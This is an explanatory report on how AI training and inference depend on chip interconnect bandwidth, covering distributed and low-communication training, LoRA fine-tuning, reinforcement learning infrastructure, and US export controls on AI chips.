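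The 8t's advantage is in the network between pods. Google connected pods of its earlier TPUs over its general data center network, according to ServeTheHome, but it connects 8t pods over a dedicated network called Virgo. Google describes Virgo only as a network for the 8t.

The two chips' roles overlap. Vahdat writes that "both chips can run various workloads", and Google also designed the 8i for post-training, the training a model gets after its main run.

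### How far have the networks converged?

**Bandwidth per chip** has largely converged between training and inference. Google's two TPUs have the same scale-up bandwidth, and the 8i has more bandwidth per calculation because its peak arithmetic speed is about a fifth lower. Even the LPU, which NVIDIA sells only for inference, has 2.5 TB/s. The Berkeley results suggest that inference chips could work with less bandwidth, but vendors are not building them that way.

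**The size of the linked group** is only partly converging between training and inference. Serving groups have grown from one server to a rack or more, and the TPU 8i can link 1,152 chips, 16 times as many as an NVL72, so a large scale-up group doesn't by itself indicate training. But a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 121,000 GB200 chips, over 100 times as many as an 8i pod holds. Serving groups also have less reason to keep growing. When Choi and colleagues increased the group from 64 chips to 256, throughput per dollar fell when the latency limit was 40 or 100 milliseconds per token, and improved only in some cases under tighter limits.

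**Traffic between groups** still differs greatly between training and inference. In Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, each GPU sent about 3 GB/s to other replicas on average. A GPU doing prefill for MiniMax-M2.5 sends about 0.9 GB/s of cache, and one in Moonshot's two-cluster design sends about 0.05 GB/s. Each cache also goes from one prefill group to one decode group, whereas gradients have to reach every replica.

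Agents could increase cache traffic because they work in many steps and may have to move a growing cache between sites. Prasanna calculates that ten new 20-step sessions per second would need about 2 Tb/s if 30% of the steps moved the cache and each token took up 0.33 MB of cache. At 890 bytes per token, as in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same sessions would need about 5 Gb/s.

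## Can one training run be spread over distant sites?

Developers can train one model across distant sites in two ways. Large companies connect a few campuses with dedicated fiber, which can carry the full gradient at every step. Smaller groups train over ordinary internet links, so their sites must exchange far less data. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of the second kind, used about 1/2,000 of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra.

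### Campuses joined by dedicated fiber

Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The number of sites and the distances between them are not public. Google used data parallelism across several nearby buildings for Gemini 2.5, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* In Iowa and Nebraska, Google has three sites about 24 kilometers apart and another about 80 kilometers away, according to SemiAnalysis. Light in fiber travels 80 kilometers in only 0.4 milliseconds.

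NVIDIA tested a much longer distance in May 2025, when it trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Epoch AI quotes a plan by Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud service, for a network "to enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". Transformer reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has said Microsoft signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Patel also thinks Microsoft and OpenAI have worked out how to train across several data centers, but he is inferring this from what the companies are doing rather than reporting a particular run.

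Developers can still get enough chips at one campus, since Colossus 2 alone has more than enough for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. The main reason to spread future runs over several sites is that few places can supply a single site with 5 or 10 gigawatts of electricity.

### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI considered an example with 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Data centers next to the plants would hold about 3.7 million GB200 chips in total, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber would connect the sites. In 100 days at 30% utilization, the chips could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 50 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

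The example assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and batches of 1.1 billion tokens. The sites exchange gradients at every step, and each step takes about 4.8 seconds of computation. To keep the delay to about 5%, an exchange has to finish within 250 milliseconds. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient comes to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits):

exchange time = 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second + 24 ms of latency ≈ 220 ms

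A link of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. It needs about 120 pairs of fibers, each pair carrying 64 channels of 800 Gb/s. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, which together add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller models. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. With batches that size, a step would take 0.27 seconds, and a 220-millisecond exchange would nearly double the training time unless it overlapped with computation. Ten times the bandwidth would shorten the exchange to about 43 milliseconds, which is still 16% of such a step.

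Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, and to spread training across sites mainly above 10 gigawatts. Long links add points of failure, and a network across several states needs many permits. A single campus could also run future training methods that need more communication. However, the example assumes that all the compute goes into pretraining, the main training run on text, and reinforcement learning is easier to spread out.

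### How DiLoCo works

Ordinary internet links are far too slow for exchanging gradients at every training step. Epoch AI puts typical home upload speeds at around 60 Mb/s. At that speed, sending the 810 GB gradient of Llama 3.1 405B once would take 30 hours.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a method that needs an exchange only once every few hundred steps. The name is short for distributed low-communication training, and each round works like this:

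1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy for a fixed number of local steps, on its own share of the data. The sites exchange nothing during this time.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones. This difference, the outer gradient, sums up all its local steps.
4. The sites average their differences.
5. A second optimizer uses the average to update the weights from the start of the round. This is the outer update, and all sites begin the next round from the result.

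Suppose a weight starts at 0.500, and two sites move it to 0.460 and 0.480. The differences are 0.040 and 0.020, which average 0.030. Subtracting that average from the starting weight gives 0.470, the same as averaging the two new weights. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds. Using momentum produced much better models than simple averaging.

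In the main test, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged data every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data and computation. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters.

### How far the traffic falls

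One DiLoCo exchange takes as much communication as one step of ordinary data parallelism, as *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) points out. The average traffic is therefore:

average traffic = traffic of one ordinary exchange ÷ (local steps × compression)

If two sites train Llama 3.1 405B and each step takes 26 seconds, exchanging data at every step requires each site to send 249 Gb/s on average. Exchanging every 100 steps reduces this to 2.5 Gb/s, and sending 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones reduces it further to 0.6 Gb/s.

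However, the chips in basic DiLoCo wait during each exchange, so the link has to be much faster than the average data rate to keep the wait short. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated how much bandwidth this model needs for the chips to spend 50% or 95% of their time computing.

| Steps between exchanges | Bandwidth for 50% computing | Bandwidth for 95% computing |
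|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary data parallelism) | 127 Gb/s | 324 Gb/s |
| 10 | 19 Gb/s | 184 Gb/s |
| 50 | 3.6 Gb/s | 60 Gb/s |
| 100 | 2.0 Gb/s | 34 Gb/s |
| 300 | 0.7 Gb/s | 13 Gb/s |

If computation is to fill 95% of the time, exchanging data a hundredth as often with basic DiLoCo reduces the required bandwidth only about tenfold. This is because ordinary data parallelism can send gradients during the backward pass, while basic DiLoCo has to fit its exchange into the remaining 5% of the time.

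Developers can't increase the number of local steps indefinitely, because the copies drift apart. In the 2023 experiments, perplexity was 2.9% higher with 1,000 local steps than with 50. Charles and colleagues found that long intervals between synchronizations harm larger models less.

### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

The next version, described in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), removes most of the waiting. It divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the chips continue to train. It also compresses the differences to 4 bits per number. With 24 fragments and 24 local steps, two sites training Llama 3.1 405B would each send a 34 GB fragment at every step, instead of all 810 GB at once every 24 steps. If each step takes 26 seconds, this requires a steady 10 Gb/s, or 2.6 Gb/s with 4-bit numbers.

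However, each site receives the combined update a few steps late. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this overlap but without the fragments failed after 500 to 900 steps, which suggests that the fragments help keep training stable.

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to synchronize, so one slow site delays the rest. Google removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Groups of chips, called learners, train independently and send fragments of the model to a central program, the syncer. The syncer can update a fragment as soon as one learner has sent it, but usually waits briefly for others. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that fails can later copy the current state from a healthy one.

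Google simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers, with one-second steps and chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed 198 Gb/s, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gb/s and its 4-bit version 0.84 Gb/s. In tests with a smaller model, 4-bit compression raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 0.09%, but 2-bit compression raised it by 32%.

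The method also helps with hardware failures. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight learners did useful work 88% of the time. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares this with 27% for conventional training that can't continue without its failed chips. A system that can continue without them reached 58%.

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using links of only 2 to 5 Gb/s. Douillard writes that the run was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training. But the comparison is "somewhat contrived", in the paper's words, because a developer planning a large conventional run would reserve more bandwidth. The stronger result is that exchanges between the regions took place entirely during computation. In separate tests with models of up to 9 billion parameters, benchmark scores were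 close to those from conventional training.

### Covenant-72B

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with participants who could join and leave freely. Each participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, with a maximum of 20. A validator program tested whether their updates improved the model and selected which ones to use.

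The peers exchanged updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 values, a peer sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

compression = (4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

This ratio is relative to 32-bit numbers, so the data is 73 times smaller than 16-bit gradients would be. Each peer also stored what it had not sent and added most of it to its next update. This error feedback probably explains why 2-bit numbers worked here but not in Google's test.

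Each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model over the internet, reached 82.1%.

Lidin and colleagues give bandwidth limits of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, which are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. After compression, one peer's update is still about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 Mb/s takes 145 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other peers at 500 Mb/s takes another 10 minutes. At those speeds, the GPUs would be computing only about 62% of the time. Links eight times as fast would roughly match the 70 seconds. Peers would have such links if, for example, the limits applied to each of their eight GPUs.

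The table compares the finished model with two models of similar size that developers trained in ordinary data centers.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
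| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as these two models, but they are old by current standards. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the models were trained on different data with different recipes. After fine-tuning for chat, Covenant-72B solved 63.9% of a set of school math problems, well below K2's 79.0%.

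Rahman puts Covenant's training compute at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used about 80 times as much, and GPT-6 Astra about 2,000 times as much. At 40% utilization, Covenant's maximum of 160 B200s would take about 200 years to complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

Epoch AI finds that decentralized training is growing about 20-fold per year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but thinks decentralized developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Even if decentralized training keeps growing 20-fold per year while frontier compute grows 4.2-fold, closing a 2,000-fold gap would take about five years.

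### The cost of more replicas

Low-communication training becomes less efficient as the number of replicas grows. Charles and colleagues compared its loss with that of ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text, with the low-communication replicas exchanging every 30 steps.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
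| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Even these small percentages matter, because the loss falls very slowly as compute grows. According to the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, using about 20% less compute would raise the loss by 1.1%. The penalty shrinks as models get larger, though with four replicas it was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion.

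The losses arise partly because replicas move in different directions. Google found that the replicas' outer gradients are almost perpendicular. The average of 16 perpendicular arrows of equal length is a quarter as long as each arrow, so the outer update becomes too small. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* corrects this by averaging lengths and directions separately, but 16 replicas still performed slightly worse than eight. In the 2023 experiments, going from eight replicas to 64 took eight times as much computation and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

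Other groups have had less success. According to Google's paper, the version of DiLoCo in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) did worse than ordinary data parallelism.

Rahman assumes bigger losses in a simulator that covers much larger runs. Seven replicas of a 160-billion-parameter model would lose about 40% of the compute, and 34 replicas about 63%. Rahman calls such extrapolations mostly pessimistic. The underlying experiments had at most 16 replicas, so the losses for hundreds of sites are very uncertain.

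### Every site needs room for the model

DiLoCo reduces communication but not memory, because every site trains a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of Covenant-72B takes 1.16 TB of the roughly 1.44 TB on eight B200s. The values stored for error feedback also need memory, so the peers moved them off the GPUs during the local steps. Llama 3.1 405B would need 6.48 TB at every site, or at least 36 B200s before counting activations. Small sites therefore limit model size, and a developer with many of them may have to train a small model on far more text than is efficient.

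Alternatively, pipeline parallelism can split each replica across several sites, but then the sites have to exchange activations for every token. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 33 kilobytes per token in each direction. A 100 Mb/s link could carry about 380 tokens per second, or 3.3 billion tokens in 100 days. Processing the model's 15.6 trillion training tokens in that time would take about 4,700 such pipelines.

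Developers can compress the activations, but the compression errors add up from site to site. Under Rahman's conservative assumptions, a pipeline across eight sites loses 44% of its effective compute to these errors, in addition to the losses from multiple replicas.

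## What can be trained on a small cluster?

By the arithmetic below, 16 H100s in two servers could adapt Llama 3.1 405B to a new task in about a day. Training the model originally took 16,384 H100s about ten weeks. The difference is mostly because fine-tuning uses much less text. Pretraining covered 15.6 trillion tokens. Baseten (2025), a company that sells model hosting, fine-tuned a model to write medical notes on up to 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each. That is up to about 180 million tokens, or roughly 1/87,000 of the pretraining total.

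Memory is a bigger obstacle than compute. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, so it needs the same 16 bytes per parameter as pretraining, which takes at least 81 H100s for this model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to each matrix:

new matrix = W + γ × B × A

W is the original matrix and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The number r is the rank, and B and A together form the adapter. The developer trains 2dr values in place of d². In Llama 3.1 405B, d is 16,384, so an adapter of rank 16 has:

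2 × 16,384 × 16 = 524,288 values, compared with 16,384² ≈ 268 million

That is 0.2% of the matrix. For the model's non-square matrices, the count is r × (rows + columns). The total over all the layers is about 623 million trainable values.

| Llama 3.1 405B | Full fine-tuning | Adapter of rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable values | 405 billion | 0.62 billion |
| Gradient at 16 bits | 810 GB | 1.2 GB |
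| Memory before activations | 6.48 TB | 0.82 TB |
| Minimum number of H100s | 81 | 11 |
| Time to send one gradient at 1 Gb/s | 1.8 hours | 10 seconds |

The frozen weights take up 810 of the 820 GB needed to train the adapter. In practice, a developer would use two whole servers, the same number that Meta used to serve the model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) makes the general point that LoRA needs only slightly more hardware than inference, while full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as inference.

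LoRA reduces memory use more than it reduces arithmetic. The backward pass still carries the error through every layer, but it skips the gradient for the frozen weights W, which leaves about 4 of the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training Llama 3.1 405B this way on Baseten's 180 million tokens would take 4 × 405 billion × 180 million ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 20% utilization, 16 H100s could do this in 26 hours.

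### How close do adapters come to full fine-tuning?

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate (the step size) for each run. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and performed equally well by the end of training. It needed a learning rate about ten times as high, and it worked well only with adapters on the feed-forward parts of the layers, whereas many earlier developers had put adapters only on the attention parts.

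LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines cites a finding that models can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorizing typical text takes about 1 bit per token. By that rule, the rank-16 adapter above could memorize about 1.2 billion tokens, far fewer than the 15.6 trillion in pretraining. The rule is rough because a model can learn a skill without memorizing the examples, but Baseten's test fits the pattern. Ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples, while ranks 8 and above kept up. LoRA's performance also dropped more than full fine-tuning's when batches were large, whatever the rank.

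Other tests are less favorable to adapters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several of them, including a 2024 study of code and mathematics with Llama-2-7B. In that study, adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning, while rank 256 matched it for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. According to the review, in some earlier reports of equal performance, the best checkpoint was chosen on the same data used for the reported results.

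Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, even when the models score equally.

Developers can also do full fine-tuning on a modest cluster if the model is small enough. *Player-1* (2026) trained models to play browser games, and each model took about 24 hours of fine-tuning on 32 H200s and 36 hours of reinforcement learning on 64. That comes to about 3,100 GPU-hours per model, compared with roughly 27 million for Llama 3.1 405B.

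### Reinforcement learning: many answers, few updates

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a typical system with three parts: a pool of inference servers, a trainer and a program called the orchestrator that connects them. One round works like this:

1. The inference servers generate several answers, or rollouts, for each task.
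2. A checker scores them, for example by running tests on the code that the model wrote.
3. The orchestrator collects the scored answers into batches and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer updates the model and sends the new weights to the inference servers.

Only the trainer runs backward passes and exchanges gradients. The inference servers don't need to communicate with each other, because each answer is independent of the rest. They can run ordinary serving software, and in *GLM-5* (2026) the training system reaches them over HTTP. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes over 70% of the time in RL for agents.

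DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made this kind of training widely known. Thinking Machines gives the scale of the run for its forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero:

10,400 steps × 32 questions × 16 answers ≈ 5.3 million answers

Each update therefore followed 512 independent generations. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the run generated and trained on 53 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so with 37 billion active parameters the total is about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/2,400 of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 5 to 20% for RL, because inference uses chips less fully than training. At that utilization, the run would take 22,000 to 88,000 H100-hours. At $2.00 to $2.40 per H100-hour, it would cost roughly $45,000 to $210,000, not counting the base model or failed experiments.

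Adapters suit RL particularly well because RL gives the model so little information. Thinking Machines estimates that common methods provide about one bit per answer, since a single score covers thousands of tokens. Even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in its RL tests on mathematics. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results, but the models it tested had only about 8 billion parameters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, also finds LoRA competitive in RL.

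### Sending only the weights that changed

The new weights are by far the largest transfer between the trainer and the inference servers. Jiang and colleagues report that copying a full trillion-parameter model from one Amazon cloud region to another takes 87.5 minutes. But only 1 to 2% of the stored values change in each step.

RL updates are often too small to change the BF16 weights that inference servers use. The learning rate is around 10⁻⁶, about a hundredth of the rate in pretraining, and a BF16 weight changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of its value. Smaller updates are lost to rounding, so developers keep 32-bit master weights in which they can add up. The inference servers don't need these updates until their total is large enough to change the BF16 weight.

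*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) used this to reduce each transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB without losing information. With a transfer after every 50 seconds of computing, a 0.2 Gb/s link is enough to keep the GPUs busy 90% of the time, whereas sending full copies would require 20 Gb/s. Miahi and Belilovsky also tested the method over the public internet.

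*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) spread RL training over up to four regions on several continents, connected at the 1 to 10 Gb/s typical of links between cloud providers. Throughput came within 8.91% of an ideal system in a single data center. The models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters.

Cursor did the same with a much larger model. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the RL for Composer 2 used GPUs in three regions and updated all 1.04 trillion parameters. After each step, the trainer uploaded the changes to ordinary cloud storage, and inference clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them, so they needed no direct connection to the training cluster. The changes came to "a handful of gigabytes". At 1 Gb/s, 5 GB takes 40 seconds to send, while a full 16-bit copy of the model would take 4.6 hours.

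The trainer is harder to spread out or shrink. At 16 bytes per parameter, Composer 2's training state would fill 58 B300 GPUs before counting activations, and those GPUs need fast links to each other. Miahi and Belilovsky also split the trainer, using a version of DiLoCo that sends only visible changes. It performed as well as DiLoCo on four models, but the largest model in their experiments had 7 billion parameters.

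### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning?

For some models, RL is no longer a small share of the compute. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model did. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same open model as Composer 2, Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the compute to additional training and RL, nearly six times as much as went into the base. The 85% includes further training on text, so the share of RL alone is lower.

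The largest developers don't publish such a breakdown. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI prioritized post-training, where extra compute brought better returns. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and relied on post-training for 18 months of progress.

The share is growing partly because RL is inefficient. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that RL yields far less information per FLOP than pretraining, which provides a correction for every token.

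A small cluster is enough for some RL, but not for the best results. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible" because it takes so many resources. Much of the compute for post-training is used for generation, though, which can run on separate groups of chips.

### Distillation

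Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher generates answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in about eight hours at 20% utilization. The text is only about 4 GB.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities provide a correction for every token, which gives the student much more information than a single score. *SRPO* (2026) combines this technique with a model's written reflections on its own attempts. With a rank-128 adapter, it reached 97.8% of the score of full fine-tuning on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and used 34% of the GPU memory. The difference in score was less than one of the competition's 30 problems. The test evaluated the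 training method, not the transfer of skills from a large model to a small one.

### Base models and later changes

Caputo (2025) argues that pretraining has been relatively easy for regulators to follow because it takes huge amounts of scarce resources, mainly chips and energy. A rule based on large linked clusters also relies on this need for resources, so it mainly affects the training of base models. It barely affects later changes to a model whose weights are already public, because fine-tuning can fit on a server or two and most of the computation in RL is inference.

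These changes can matter as much as a new base model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when discussing a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to pace AI development partly by pretraining loss. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before RL. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's scores for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's own combined measure of capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to RL.

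Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more RL, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behavior. A limit on large clusters could create a similar incentive.

Post-training still depends on a strong base model. If a model never solves a task, every attempt gets the same score and RL has nothing to reinforce. Cursor tested this dependence by giving a 30-billion-parameter model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by identical RL. The versions that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it.

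Researchers disagree about how far post-training can extend a base model's abilities. Some argue that RL mostly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already reach in several attempts. Cursor found that RL improved Composer 2's results even when the model had several attempts at each task, which suggests that RL added some new ability. The full training raised the score on Cursor's own coding benchmark from 36.0% for the base model, Kimi K2.5, to 61.3%. On a public benchmark of software problems in several languages, the gain was smaller, from 65.1% to 73.7%.

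Cursor and SpaceXAI are now training a much larger model from scratch on Colossus 2, with ten times as much total compute. This suggests that a developer can still gain a lot from a new base model.

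## How have laws and treaty drafts used interconnect bandwidth?

US export controls have limited the link speed of individual chips, while reporting rules and a treaty draft have used network speed to decide which chips count as one cluster. As of December 2026, the main US export rules for AI chips set no limit on link speed, although some exporters still have to report it.

### October 2022: a limit of 600 GB/s

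In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's use of advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance.

A chip needed a license only if it could transfer at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions and all connections except those to memory, and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second therefore scores 4,800. NVIDIA's A100 narrowly met both conditions, with 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and a score of 4,992.

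Because the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, NVIDIA could keep selling to China by slowing down only the links. Export Compliance Daily reported that the company developed the A800 and H800 to comply with the rule. These were versions of the A100 and H100 with 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The H800's connection to the rest of its server added 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s. The H800 could therefore keep the H100's computing-speed score of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

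| Chip | NVLink bandwidth | Processing score | License for China under the 2022 rule | License for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 15,800 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 GB/s | 2,368 | No | No, until April 2025 |

### October 2023: Commerce drops the limit

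A year later, Commerce removed the link condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a data center chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) attributes the change to public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives a more specific reason, which is that officials had learned that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

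Commerce also added a threshold for performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data center chip with a score as low as 1,600 now needed a license if its density was at least 5.92. The threshold was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips into an equally powerful system. Officials said it would capture the A800 and H800, but both chips already scored above 4,800, so dropping the interconnect bandwidth condition was enough to capture them.

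In the 2023 rule, the bureau told a commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate condition, but the new criteria for restricted chips contain no transfer rate.

The link condition had probably also helped keep gaming chips out of the controls, since they compute quickly but have slow links. Without it, Commerce needed other ways to treat them separately, so it added an exemption for consumer chips that depends partly on whether the maker designed or marketed them for data centers. For a small number of high-end gaming chips, exporters had to notify the government before shipping them to China.

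### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known model trained on chips with reduced interconnect bandwidth. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. NVIDIA had slowed the NVLink connections within each server, but not the network between servers. Each GPU had a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand card, as fast as the network cards in Meta's H100 cluster.

According to its technical report, DeepSeek adapted to the slower NVLink by avoiding tensor parallelism, which would have put the most traffic on these links. Instead, it divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

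DeepSeek also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token's row of activations crossed InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then carried it to the GPUs that needed it. DeepSeek puts the usable NVLink speed at 160 GB/s in each direction, 3.2 times the 50 GB/s of InfiniBand. NVLink could therefore deliver a row to about three GPUs in the time InfiniBand took to bring it to the server. Communication took about as long as computation, but DeepSeek overlapped the two and hid nearly all of the delay.

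Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so the sizing rule gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Each H800 therefore did about 340 trillion useful FLOP per second, compared with about 400 trillion for each H100 in Meta's Llama run. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, which is faster, while its mixture-of-experts model needed more communication than Llama.

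Slower NVLink would not have stopped Meta's run either. The 240 GB that each GPU sent over NVLink per step would have taken 1.2 seconds on an H800 instead of 0.5. If none of the extra time overlapped with computation, a 6.2-second step would have been about 11% longer.

The 2022 limit failed to prevent this kind of training mainly because it slowed the links within servers but not the network between them, which large runs also depend on. The H800 also kept more than 40% of the H100's NVLink bandwidth, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about the effect of much stricter limits. It is also weak evidence about the largest runs, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra took about 280 times as much compute.

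Without a matching run on H100s, it is unclear exactly how much the slower links reduced performance. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each GPU's processing units for communication, but NVIDIA did the same on H100s, so the export rule is not the only reason for reserving them.

### April 2025: bandwidth returns with the H20

The 2023 rule limited processing performance but not interconnect bandwidth, so NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, kept the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and cut arithmetic speed instead. It had 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Its processing score was 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which controls began for a chip of its performance density.

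On April 9, 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. It also restricted AMD's MI308, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*.

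The H20 was better suited to inference than to training. Decode depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and Moonshot's two-cluster design used H20s for all its decoding. It would take about 110,000 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of the 16,384 H100s in Meta's Llama run. A rule that restricts chips based on their memory and link bandwidth can therefore affect inference more than training, even if it is meant to prevent the construction of supercomputers.

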